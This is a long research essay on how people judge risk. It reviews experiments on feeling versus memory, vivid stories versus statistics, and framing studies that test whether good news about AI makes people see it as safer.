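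In this literature, the main alternative to feeling as an explanation is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann tested the two against each other in *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), and they say this was the first such test. They showed 33 students at the University of Basel every pairing of 24 types of cancer, 276 pairs in all, and asked which of the two kills more people in Switzerland each year. The students won or lost a few hundredths of a franc on each pair. They also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and rated each cancer on 12 characteristics that make up a standard measure of dread, such as whether it is certain to be fatal.

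For each pair of cancers, the researchers checked whether the student had picked the one with more remembered deaths or the one with the higher dread score. Where both measures made a prediction, memory matched 74% of the choices and dread matched 54%, barely better than chance. But when the students said how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer, memory and dread did about equally well, at 60% and 62%.

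Memory and dread were closer in a second study, with 85 students and 41 causes of death from floods to heart disease. When one group judged which cause kills more people, memory matched 82% of the choices and the best measure of dread matched 77%. When another group judged which cause carried "a higher risk of dying from it", the figures were 79% and 77%, a difference that could easily be chance. Pachur and colleagues take this as a sign that feeling matters more when the question is about risk than when it is about numbers of deaths. That would fit the suspicion that feelings affect general risk ratings in particular. The support is weak, though, because each group had only about 40 students and the gap shrank only from five points to two.

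The cancer study makes it easier to separate remembered deaths from dread, because the two were unrelated across the 24 cancers. In the second study they were strongly correlated, at 0.73, so it is harder to tell which one the students used. Many probably used both. About 35% of the students, the largest group, were best described as comparing remembered deaths first and turning to dread if that didn't decide the answer. Another 32% were best described as combining the two. Only 16% seemed to rely on just one.

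The success of memory in these studies may not be much reason to expect it to dominate judgments about catastrophic AI risk. Even for cancer, the students' memories favoured one of the two types in only a quarter of the pairs, whereas their dread scores did so in nearly two-thirds. Nobody knows anyone who died when AI escaped human control, so a person who looks for examples will find none and may rely on feeling instead. This is an extrapolation from Swiss students judging familiar diseases.

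Examples from news, films and novels did not help predict the students' estimates once Pachur and colleagues had accounted for personal experience and dread. If the same holds for AI, a news report about a cure is unlikely to reassure people just by giving them another success to remember.

### An attempt to change both

Because Pachur and colleagues only measured memories and feelings, they couldn't show that either caused the judgments. In *How do People Judge Risk*, Efendić (2021) tried to change both. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, including Alzheimer's disease, homicide and fire. For each cause, he randomly varied whether they had to list two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it, and whether they saw a picture, such as a photograph of a cancerous stomach lining. The participants then estimated the annual number of deaths from it and how much public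 money should be spent to save one person from it.

When people had to think of eight deaths instead of two, their median estimate rose from 25,000 to 30,000 a year, and the median sum rose from 40,000 to 50,000. The pictures had no detectable effect on either figure. Efendić concludes that memory may have the stronger influence on judgments of risk.

The comparison between memory and feeling was uneven because the pictures barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), they lowered the average rating from 18.5 to 17.4. Death from stomach cancer is unpleasant to think about even without a photograph, so there was little room to make it worse. Efendić acknowledges that he may have changed memory more successfully than feeling. We can learn very little from such a small change in feeling about what a larger one would do.

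It is also unclear whether the other intervention worked through memory. In 63% of cases, participants could not name anyone who had died of the cause in question. They may instead have inferred from the request for eight names that such deaths are common, since a researcher presumably wouldn't ask for eight if hardly anyone could supply them. This inference should also have affected people who could name nobody, and Efendić found no significant effect in those cases. But that is weak evidence against this explanation, because the overall effect was small.

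Efendić also tested whether memory and feeling form a chain, in which people who recall more deaths feel worse and therefore give higher estimates. The data were consistent with this, but the 95% interval for the chain's effect on estimated deaths was just above zero (0.001 to 0.017), and he warns against reading too much into it. If the chain is real, examples would affect judgment partly by changing how people feel, so memory and feeling would not be competing explanations.

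Participants in the studies by Pachur and colleagues and by Efendić judged causes of death, most of which have no benefits, and the feelings involved were almost entirely negative. Neither study gave participants good news. The two papers are a reason to doubt that people judge every risk mainly by feeling, but they don't show what happens when someone reads that a technology has cured a patient.

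### Inferring risk from benefit

People might also infer risk from benefit using a general belief about how the two go together. Finucane and colleagues argue that society bans things that are both dangerous and useless, which leaves three combinations of risk and benefit. If those three are equally common, a third of technologies are dangerous, but half of the useful ones are. A reader who reasons this way and learns only that a technology is useful should therefore think it more likely to be dangerous than they did before.

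In the replication, people who read about high benefits lowered their ratings of risk, the reverse of what this reasoning implies. The risk texts also had the reverse effect. By this reasoning, a dangerous technology is certain to be useful, but people who read about high risks lowered their ratings of the benefits, and people who read about low risks raised them. Only the low-benefit texts had an effect in the implied direction, slightly lowering perceived risk. If participants were drawing inferences, they were mostly not drawing them from the pattern that Finucane and colleagues describe.

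Readers may instead have expected useful things to be safe because competent manufacturers tend to make products that are both. The high-benefit text also said that nuclear power supplies a substantial proportion of American electricity, and a reader could reasonably infer that such a widely used technology has few accidents. The inverse relationship is also hard to explain as a simple lack of thought. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, found it among Swedes who enjoy thinking and found the opposite among those who don't. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tie its strength to people's capacity for reflection.

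In an exploratory analysis, Efendic and colleagues found that when a text addressed either risk or benefit, the change in that rating could statistically account for the change in the other. This does little to settle whether the link is feeling or inference, because readers whose view of the benefits improved most may also have come to like the technology most, or they may have drawn the strongest conclusions from what they read.

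I think affect is probably part of the explanation, mostly because of the experiments on mood and time pressure, but the evidence is circumstantial. A few well-designed studies could change my view.

### When a lower estimate is a mistake

Relying on feeling can lead to accurate judgments of risk. When Pachur and colleagues compared the students' dread with Swiss mortality statistics, the more dreaded cause of death was also the deadlier one in 77% of pairs in the mixed set, though dread did no better than chance for cancers. No such statistics exist for catastrophic AI risk, so the best available test is whether people change their estimates by about as much as the evidence warrants, given their other beliefs.

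The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a person thinks an AI system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If it is reliable, the chance that it causes some specific serious harm is 5%, and if it is unreliable, the chance is 25%. The person's overall estimate should be halfway between, at 15%. They then read a success story that is twice as likely to occur if the system is reliable. The odds of reliability go from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of two-thirds, and the new estimate is

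(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 25%) = 11.7%.

This person was right to lower their estimate of the risk after learning about a benefit, but an estimate of 7% would be too low. No success story, however wonderful, should bring it below 5%.

If the story came from a promoter who would have found one like it whether or not the system was reliable, the story is equally likely either way, and the estimate should stay at 15%. Suppose the system succeeds in 20% of cases if it is reliable and in 10% if it isn't. A success in a randomly chosen case is twice as likely if the system is reliable, as before. But a promoter who can look through 50 cases will find at least one success more than 99% of the time even if the system is unreliable, so hearing about that success should lower the estimate only from 15% to about 14.9%. The man with Castleman's disease became news because his treatment worked, and readers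 can't tell from his story how many other searches failed.

A story can also be evidence of capability, meaning what a system is able to do, as distinct from how dependably it does it. Suppose the person is unsure whether a system is highly capable, again with equal odds, and thinks highly capable systems are the more dangerous ones, with a 25% chance of causing the harm against 5% for the rest. The starting estimate is 15% again. If the success story is twice as likely to come from a highly capable system, the new estimate is

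(2/3 × 25%) + (1/3 × 5%) = 18.3%.

So the same evidence, with the same strength, should make this person more worried. A promoter's selection of examples also often weakens evidence of capability less than evidence of reliability. A single real cure is weak evidence of how often a system fails, but it proves that the system can find a cure. If weaker systems could never have found it, it remains evidence of greater capability however hard the promoter searched for the example.

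Some abilities help attackers as well as defenders. For example, an AI model might find a flaw in a proposed standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message, before anyone has started using the standard.

This would be good news for defenders, because the flaw would be found before anyone depended on the standard. But the ability to find such a flaw would be just as useful to someone who wants to break a system that people already rely on. A reader could reasonably become less worried that a weak standard will be adopted and more worried that criminals or governments will use AI to attack existing ones. Which change should be larger depends on who has access to such models and how quickly defenders can replace broken standards. A reader who just felt impressed and rated AI as safer in general would have missed the greater risk of attacks.

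People disagree about whether more capable systems are more dangerous. Someone might think that such systems are safer overall because they follow instructions better and make fewer careless errors, even though they could do more harm. That person should find the same story reassuring. Two careful readers can therefore change their risk ratings in opposite directions, and a researcher who sees only that the average rating fell can't tell how many readers made a mistake.

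### What a study would have to measure

To call the drop a bias, researchers have to establish what the readers should have concluded. They need to ask for the probability of a specific harm, separately from how bad it would be, before and after the message, and include a comparison group that reads something irrelevant. They also need to ask what readers think the story is evidence of, including how much more likely such a success is if the system is reliable, whether the company would have published one anyway, and whether greater capability makes the harm more or less likely. They can then do the arithmetic above for each reader. If someone's own beliefs imply an estimate of 11.7% and they answer 8%, the extra 3.7-point drop is an error given those beliefs.

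These questions may prompt people to reason in a way they otherwise wouldn't. Researchers could avoid this by varying the evidence instead. They could give everyone the same success story, but tell half of them that it was drawn at random from all the system's cases and the other half that the company picked it as the best of 50. Readers who treat the story as evidence of reliability should be much less reassured when they know that the company picked it. If both groups believed what they were told and still lowered their estimates of risk by the same amount, at least one group would be responding wrongly.

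Even that result would not show that feeling was responsible. Readers might ignore how the story was selected because it made them feel good about AI, or because it never occurred to them that the selection mattered. To distinguish these explanations, the study would also have to measure readers' feelings about AI, and preferably change those feelings without giving any information about AI's risks.

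## What a vivid story adds to the facts

A benefit story nearly always contains benefit information. Readers of the article about Jorie Kraus learn that doctors used AI to find an old epilepsy drug for a child's genetic disorder, but they could have learned the same from one dry sentence. If they then rate AI as less risky, the sentence alone might have had the same effect. The brochure-like texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives lowered risk ratings without any story. The story's added effect is the difference between the article's effect and the sentence's.

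Few experiments make exactly that comparison. Most compare a story with different facts, such as one patient's recovery with the success rate among 500 patients. The two groups of readers then see different evidence as well as different prose, and either difference could explain why their opinions differ.

Stories also differ from plain facts in several ways, and people tend to call all of these differences "vividness". The baby walker and the sitting room in Minnesota are concrete details. A reader's relief that the doctors found something is an emotion. Jorie is a single identified person rather than a group such as "children with rare disorders". The path from diagnosis to discovery is a plot, which can absorb readers so thoroughly that they stop arguing with the message. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation.

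Each ingredient can occur without the others. An engineer's account of a cooling pump may be detailed but stir no emotion. News of a famine is upsetting even without names or a plot. An experiment that gives one group all four ingredients and the other group none can show that stories have an effect, but it can't show which ingredients are responsible.

### Vivid wording and pictures

For decades, psychologists expected vivid messages to be more persuasive but mostly failed to show it. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1982 and called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise reported that vividness often had no effect on attitudes, and that it sometimes made a message more persuasive and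 sometimes less.

Kisielius and Sternthal thought they could predict the effect of a vivid message from how favourable the information is that people have available when they make a judgment. A photograph of a surgical robot might remind one person of a successful operation and another of an accident, and so push their attitudes in opposite directions. They had tested this idea in experiments two years earlier, in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*. Blondé and Girandola calculated that replacing words with pictures in those experiments changed attitudes by −0.46, −0.28 and 0.16 standard deviations. Each experiment had fewer than 100 people, so any of the three changes could be due to chance.

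Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. On average, vivid messages improved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. The effect on attitudes means that about 62% of people who get the vivid message have a more favourable attitude than the average person who gets the plain one. If vividness had no effect, this would be 50%.

These averages are probably too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They describe the findings as unchanged, but only the direction stayed the same. They also had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without means and standard deviations, and these presumably had small effects. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find nothing. The standard test for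 this gave p-values of 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions. They concluded that publication bias was unlikely, but p-values this low leave some doubt. An effect on attitudes of about 0.2 seems a better guess than 0.3.

The results also varied widely. In a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, people who heard a concretely worded editorial agreed with it 0.46 standard deviations less than people who heard an abstract version. Frey and Eagly suggested that the colourful material had distracted listeners from the argument. In 1988, Rebecca Collins and colleagues found that people judged vivid messages more persuasive, although these messages changed their own attitudes no more than plain ones did. Companies and campaigners may therefore overestimate how much a vivid story persuades.

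Vividness improved attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations more when the topic was positive than when it was negative, which seems to favour benefit stories. But every experiment that Blondé and Girandola classed as positive was about a commercial product, and most of the negative ones were health warnings, so the difference could be between selling and warning rather than between good and bad news. An advertisement is still a fair comparison for an AI company's story about a patient its model helped. The finding suggests that vivid detail can make people like a product more, which is the first link in the causal chain, but none of the averages concerns perceived risk.

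### One person or many

Blondé and Girandola also compared kinds of vividness. Personal testimonials had a larger effect on intentions than other kinds, by 0.45 standard deviations, and concrete wording had a smaller one, by 0.34. But the testimonial result rests on five experiments. Three come from a single paper, and a fourth has an effect of 2.22 standard deviations, which is very large for a short message. Testimonials had no clear advantage in changing attitudes.

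When experimenters compared a personal account directly with statistics, the difference in attitudes was close to zero. The two clearest comparisons in the meta-analysis gave effects of 0.12 and −0.08. Freling and colleagues concluded in a 2020 meta-analysis that statistics generally persuade more, but that anecdotes do better when people are emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat or a danger to their own health.

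It isn't obvious which case a story about an AI cure belongs to. The subject is health, and the illness is frightening. But the reader usually doesn't have the illness, and the threat in the story is the illness, which AI cures. A story about someone harmed by an AI system would fit the conditions that Freling and colleagues describe at least as well.

The best-known claim about single individuals comes from research on charity. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more money after reading about one identified child in need than after reading statistics about many. Writers on persuasion have relied on this identified-victim effect ever since, but a much larger replication failed to reproduce it.

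Even if the identified-victim effect is real under some conditions, it would be a poor basis for predicting how people respond to stories about AI's benefits. Readers who feel sympathy for a hungry child can act on it by giving, but the man with Castleman's disease is in remission and needs nothing from them. The charity experiments also did not ask people to judge how dangerous anything was. A named patient may still make AI seem safer than an unnamed group would, but the effect is not evidence of this.

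### The same facts with and without a story

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, came closer to adding a story while holding the facts constant. They asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts had rated each of four invented companies positively. Before seeing anything about a company, people had no reason to guess anything but 50%. They then saw one analyst's rating, positive or negative. For two of the companies, the rating came with a paragraph explaining it. One analyst, for example, praised executives who combined vision with discipline and had steered the company calmly through difficult times.

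After making a guess, participants learned whether the verdict was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different one, neither the verdict nor the paragraph was useful evidence, so their guess should have gone back to 50%.

The final guess was still 1.3 points away from 50% in the verdict's direction when participants saw only a verdict, and 4.2 points away when they also read a paragraph. The paragraph therefore added about three points, even though participants knew it was about another company. The researchers had tested everyone's understanding of the rules beforehand, and accurate guesses improved the chance of winning $30. The extra effect was about the same in another experiment where people learned that the information was irrelevant before they read it.

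About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the irrelevant story had not influenced them. People were more confident in their guesses after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict, although those guesses were less accurate.

Tone also seems to matter, though the evidence for this is weaker. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the glowing or damning paragraphs with more neutral ones, the paragraphs added only 0.9 points, which could be chance. The original paragraphs added 2.4 points when people read them as text, but the gap between 2.4 and 0.9 could also be chance, so the comparison doesn't firmly establish their conclusion that neutral stories eliminate the effect. A different experiment gives the conclusion some support. People recorded themselves describing the company after learning that the information was irrelevant, and the emotional tone of their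 voices followed a story's direction about twice as strongly as a bare verdict's.

Musolff and colleagues attribute this to what they call mental simulation. A glowing description brings successful companies to mind, so people start with a more optimistic view, which they cannot fully undo after learning that the description was about another firm. This account involves memory as well as feeling, so the results do not show which matters more.

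These "stories" had no patient, no suspense and hardly any events. They were an analyst's opinion in colourful language, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of detail with a positive or negative tone. The results also combine praise and criticism, so they do not show whether praise alone has the same effect. Despite these limits, the experiment is the clearest evidence that a vivid account can influence a judgment to which it is irrelevant. Similarly, a reader who realises that the Castleman's story is no evidence about chatbots may set it aside when judging them and still feel slightly better about them. The effect was small, though, at three points on a scale of 100, and readers of real news are rarely told so clearly that a story is irrelevant.

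### What is left after a day

People rarely judge a technology minutes after reading about it. A legislator who receives a story from a constituent may not vote on anything related for months. A story could therefore matter more than a statistic with the same initial effect if the story's effect lasts longer.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how much of a story's effect on people's judgments remains after one day. They told 985 people about three invented products. For one product, people saw a statistic, such as that four of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a single review with six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one of these, a man waits a long time for sushi that falls apart on the plate, has a rude waiter and decides never to return. For the third product, people saw no extra information.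 They then estimated how likely a randomly chosen review of each product was to be positive, and answered the same questions again the next day.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief right after reading | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Change remaining a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the change lost | 73% | 33% |
| People who correctly recalled what kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

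At first, the statistic had slightly more influence than the story, as it should have, since it usually summarised many reviews and the story described only one. A day later, the story had more than twice the influence of the statistic, because most people had forgotten the statistic and only 7% could give the exact figures.

Graeber and colleagues favour interference as the explanation, which happens when similar memories get in the way of the one a person is looking for. A story about sushi falling apart is distinctive, while a statistic such as "four of 13 were positive" is easily confused with numbers about other products. If this is right, the gap between stories and statistics should grow as people take in more information, and it did grow as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Stories should also interfere with each other when they are alike, and a story's effect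 did fade faster when the others shared its details.

The researchers also asked some people to imagine a typical review when they saw a statistic. This made no difference to their beliefs at the time, but the statistic had more influence a day later, apparently because the imagined review made it easier to remember. Among people who correctly remembered what they had seen, stories and statistics kept almost the same influence. Stories therefore seem to keep their influence longer because people remember them better, not because people defend them more stubbornly.

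Emotion played a fairly small part in recall. Some participants read stories with mixed or neutral details, which gave little sense of whether the customer was pleased. Recall fell from 61% to 55% for mixed stories and to 49% for neutral ones, still far above the 27% for statistics. Neutral stories therefore kept about two-thirds of the advantage over statistics. In *Learning From False Stories*, by contrast, tone appeared to be essential. The two results are compatible if distinctive detail helps people remember a story and tone determines which way it shifts their judgments.

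This finding applies to good news better than most do. People remembered positive reviews as well as negative ones, and the effects of positive and negative stories on beliefs faded at about the same rate. But unlike readers of a news story, participants knew that the information would be worth money the next day. The beliefs were also about the thing the story described, so the experiments don't show whether a lower estimate of AI's risks would last as long as a higher estimate of its benefits.

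Interference may also limit how well people remember stories about AI's benefits. The stories of Jorie Kraus and the man with Castleman's disease are already much alike. Someone who reads ten such stories may be unable to tell them apart, so they should remember less of the tenth than of the first. Under the affect heuristic, though, readers could forget the patients and still feel warmer about AI. Graeber and colleagues measured beliefs and recall but not lasting feelings, so their experiments can't rule this out.

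### Hearing instead of reading

The experiments on reviews and companies did not measure how people judge a technology's risks. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) did so in *Language modality influences risk perception*, but they used no stories. In three experiments with 984 people in total, participants either read or listened to the same descriptions of new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a power mat. Each gave both advantages and disadvantages. The speakers were told to sound neutral, and the readers saw the same photograph of a speaker as the listeners and heard the general instructions in the same voice.

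In the three experiments, listeners rated the new technologies as less risky than readers did, by 0.36, 0.34 and 0.58 points on a nine-point scale, and as more beneficial, by 0.39, 0.19 and 0.40 points. In the first experiment, neither difference was large enough on its own to rule out chance, but the gap between benefit and risk was clearly wider for listeners. In the third, which the researchers had registered in advance, both differences were clear.

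The second and third of these experiments also measured how people felt about the technologies, which the experiments with texts about nuclear power did not. Listeners liked the technologies more, by 0.31 and 0.42 points on an 11-point scale. When Geipel and colleagues adjusted for liking, the effect of listening on the difference between the risk and benefit ratings shrank from 0.54 points to 0.10 in one experiment and from 0.99 to 0.43 in the other. This is what the affect heuristic predicts. Because the words were identical, the result is also hard to explain as a reasonable inference from the content.

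These results do not prove that feelings made listeners more favourable than readers. The researchers randomly assigned people to listen or read, but they could not randomly assign how much people liked the technologies. They measured liking partly by asking how good or bad people found each technology, which is close to asking them to weigh its risks and benefits overall. Listeners may also have paid less attention and missed some of the disadvantages. They reported feeling less involved than readers and enjoyed the task less, though tests of what they had noticed showed no consistent difference. Absorption in the recording evidently does not explain their more favourable views.

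Listening made no difference for nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food. Geipel and colleagues suggest this is because people already have stable feelings about familiar technologies. These three are also far more controversial than a power mat, so familiarity may not be the only reason. Most people have now heard a good deal about AI, so as a general category it probably resembles nuclear energy more than vaccine strips. The effect is more likely for a new AI product that a listener first hears about in a podcast.

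A calm voice reading out advantages and disadvantages has no character or plot, so the comparison with stories is limited. But the result shows that presentation can change perceived risk while the facts stay the same, by about as much as the half-point drop that benefit texts produced on a slightly longer scale. Musolff and colleagues found a weaker hint of this. Their irrelevant stories had an extra effect of 3.5 points as videos and 2.4 as text, but that difference could be due to chance.

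### Stories that people write about themselves

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives, whereas a news story is about somebody else. A person answers questions about their circumstances, and the system writes an opening in which an event disrupts an ordinary day. The person then continues the story, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. The system mostly supplied concrete details, such as a street or a kitchen, and the participants supplied most of the emotion.

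The researchers tested the system in two experiments, each on a different issue. The first had 1,007 American participants. Those who used the system on the main issue wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, which had 894 participants, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted services such as payments and navigation. In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by experts on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. All participants then rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and answered questions about policy.

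| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, compared with the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

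The personalised stories made both issues feel much closer, but only the satellite stories changed policy attitudes by much. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Consistent with this, the personalised story moved attitudes to science funding by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert-written story among people who knew little about the subject, but no more among the rest. Other differences between the two experiments, including the questions used to measure attitudes, could still explain the contrast.

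Plot seems to have mattered less than personal relevance. In a statistical analysis of both experiments, absorption in the story by itself explained almost none of the effect on attitudes, while feeling close explained a good part of it. This analysis has the same weakness as Geipel and colleagues' analysis of liking, because nobody assigned people to feel close or absorbed. The researchers also had to assume that closeness led to absorption rather than the reverse.

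The 14-month wait was among the details participants most often praised for making the issue real, but also among those they most often called unbelievable. Some said they became so caught up in their own predicament that they thought less about science funding as a policy. A story about AI's benefits could fail in the same two ways if readers doubt that AI made the difference or think only about the patient.

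The figures of 0.16 and 0.54 measure the advantage of a story that people help to write about themselves over an ordinary story about the same issue. They do not show how much a story adds to plain facts, because neither experiment had a group that read the facts alone. Neither experiment separated the effect of the personal details from the effect of writing.

The personalised stories also made only risks vivid. Participants imagined a delayed appointment or a day without working payments, then said how much they supported spending that might prevent it. There is no good reason to assume that an equally personal story about AI catching someone's cancer early would reduce their concern about AI by the same amount, since Efendic and colleagues found a much larger spillover from risk information than from benefit information. Ashkinaze and colleagues themselves say that researchers still need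 to test positive futures.

The science funding experiment included one benefit story, as the expert-written comparison. It described a girl cured of cancer by immunotherapy and was designed to build support for science. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, its readers felt that science funding was 0.44 standard deviations closer to their own lives. Their attitudes to science funding were 0.07 standard deviations less favourable, a difference well within chance, and on average they did not rate American science as more beneficial to them personally. This was a single story on a subject that most Americans already support, and the experiment did not measure whether participants thought science was dangerous.

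## Experiments with positive messages about AI

Several teams have run framing experiments on AI, which randomly assign people to messages that stress different sides of an issue and compare their answers. Most of these experiments asked questions such as whether people support developing AI or whether its benefits outweigh its risks, rather than how risky they think it is. The results are therefore fairly good evidence on whether good news makes people more favourable to AI, but much weaker evidence on whether it makes them think AI is safer.

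### A sentence of praise

The oldest of these experiments took place in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. About a quarter also read that some people say AI can make us safer, improve lives and "solve many of the world's problems". Another quarter read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both sentences or neither. Everyone then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, funding research on it with public money, and banning it.

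The researchers combined the three answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more support. People who read the praise averaged 2.59, those who read the warning 2.41, those who read both 2.55, and those who read neither 2.50. Compared with reading neither, the praise raised support by 0.09 points and the warning lowered it by the same amount. Either change could be due to chance, but the gap between the praise and warning groups was too large to be.

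Some participants also saw pictures. These made no difference overall but seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the praise and saw the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning and saw the murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. These are the highest and lowest results from 16 combinations, each with only about 120 people, so chance probably exaggerates the gap.

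Bingaman and colleagues thought a single sentence may have been too weak, and that a frame inside a news story might have a stronger effect.

### A full article about the benefits

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested longer messages on an online sample that matched the American population in age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and 1,330 people read nothing else. Another 829 also read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition, and teaching tailored to each student. The remaining 877 read an article of about the same length on what could go wrong in the same areas. It warned, for example, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with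 teachers.

Participants then rated on seven-point scales whether AI would have a negative or positive impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The benefits article raised the average of these ratings by 0.40 points compared with the group that read only the definition, and the risks article lowered it by 0.80. On whether the benefits of developing AI outweigh the risks or the reverse, the benefits article moved people 0.24 points towards the benefits, and the risks article moved them 0.67 points towards the risks. (The researchers report exactly the same two figures for support for developing AI, so one pair may be a copying error.)

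The shift of 0.24 points is about 0.14 standard deviations, judging by its p-value, compared with an estimated 0.10 or so for the single sentence of praise in 2020. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but the article's effect doesn't seem much larger, even though it was more than 20 times as long.

The shift also doesn't show that anyone thought AI less risky. Before reading the article, someone might have rated AI's benefits at 5 out of 7 and its risks at 6. Afterward, they might raise the benefits to 6 and leave the risks alone, or raise the benefits and lower the risks to 5.5 each. Both changes make the ratings equal, so they should shift the answer to the combined question by the same amount, but only the second involves the affect heuristic. The researchers acknowledge that their question may have kept people from expressing a more nuanced view.

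Two other questions come closer to measuring a spillover, since the benefits article presumably gave readers no direct reason to change their answers. One was how important it is for the federal government to regulate the further development of AI. The researchers had predicted that the benefits article would reduce support for regulation, but it did not. The risks article raised support by 0.21 points. The other question was whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications. The benefits article again had no detectable effect, while the risks article raised agreement by 0.31 points. If the benefits article had made AI seem much safer, readers would probably have wanted somewhat less caution. This evidence is indirect, though, because people can think AI is fairly safe and still want scientists to check.

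*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which seems to draw on the same survey, describes eight more questions about how concerned people are by particular uses of AI. In one, an AI robot recommends treatment for the respondent's cancer, and in another, criminals use AI-generated calls to trick people into giving their credit card numbers. If participants answered these questions after reading the articles, the data for a better test may already exist, because concern about a specific scam is much closer to perceived risk than a judgment of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

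The way the researchers dealt with careless readers makes all these results less certain. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the comparison group had no article, so nobody in it could be removed for this reason. The people left in the two article groups were therefore probably more patient than those in the comparison group, even though the original assignment was random. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, more than a third of the people assigned an article are missing from the results.

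If a third of people hurry through surveys and are 0.6 points more favourable to AI than everyone else, removing them from the article groups lowers both groups' averages by 0.2 points relative to the comparison group, whatever the articles contain. The true effects on the combined question would then be about +0.44 for the benefits article and −0.47 for the risks article, which are nearly equal in size. If people who hurry are instead 0.6 points less favourable, the benefits article would have had almost no effect (+0.04) and the risks article a larger effect than it seems (−0.87).

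The gap of 0.91 points between the two articles doesn't depend on this, because the researchers applied the same time limit to both. So the articles clearly changed opinion, but it is less clear how much of the change came from the good news. The result for regulation has the same weakness. If patient people support regulation more, which seems plausible, removing the impatient ones could have hidden a real drop in support among readers of the benefits article. The researchers could have avoided the problem by giving the comparison group an unrelated article with the same time limit.

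### Good news about energy, and views of AI in general

The affect heuristic predicts that good news about one use of AI will improve people's view of its other effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) come closest to testing this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They ran their experiment in 2025 with 2,142 Americans, after excluding inattentive people. They removed the fastest 5% within each group, which is fairer than removing fast readers from only some groups.

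The positive message was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Combined with efficiency policies and cleaner electricity, the cut could reach 40%, and carbon emissions could fall by up to 90%. The negative message was that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland, and that AI's worldwide electricity use could come to rival that of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden. Some readers saw the information attributed to scientists and others to a news article, which made almost no difference. A comparison group read nothing.

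Participants then used scales from −100 to 100 to say whether AI would affect various things negatively or positively.

| Change compared with people who read nothing | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's impact on humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| AI's impact on the person's own life | +3.3 (could be chance) | −5.7 |
| AI's impact on the person's own work | −2.3 (could be chance) | −5.7 |
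| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Both messages strongly affected views of AI and the environment, which was their subject. The question about humanity is more useful for studying spillovers. The bad news did carry over to it, but there was no clear sign that the good news did. (The effects of the bad news on people's expectations for their own life and work are less reliable. They were no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out adjustments for things like age and previous use of AI.)

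The question about humanity had a scale from negative to positive, so it combined harms and benefits, as the Georgia State question does, rather than measuring risk alone. People should have given higher answers if they had come to see AI as less dangerous, or if they had merely counted the energy savings as good for humanity. A clear rise would therefore have been hard to interpret, but the answers hardly changed, which is evidence against a large effect of either kind.

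A small effect is still quite possible. The p-value of 0.57 implies a 95% interval of roughly −4.5 to +8 points for the effect of the good news. In the replication with nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, about a fifth of the change in perceived benefit carried over to perceived risk. If the same fraction applied here, views of AI's impact on humanity would have risen by about four points, which is well inside the interval. An experiment of this size would miss an effect that small about three times out of four, and would need around five times as many people to detect it reliably. The result does count against the idea that any good news about AI makes people much more relaxed about it.

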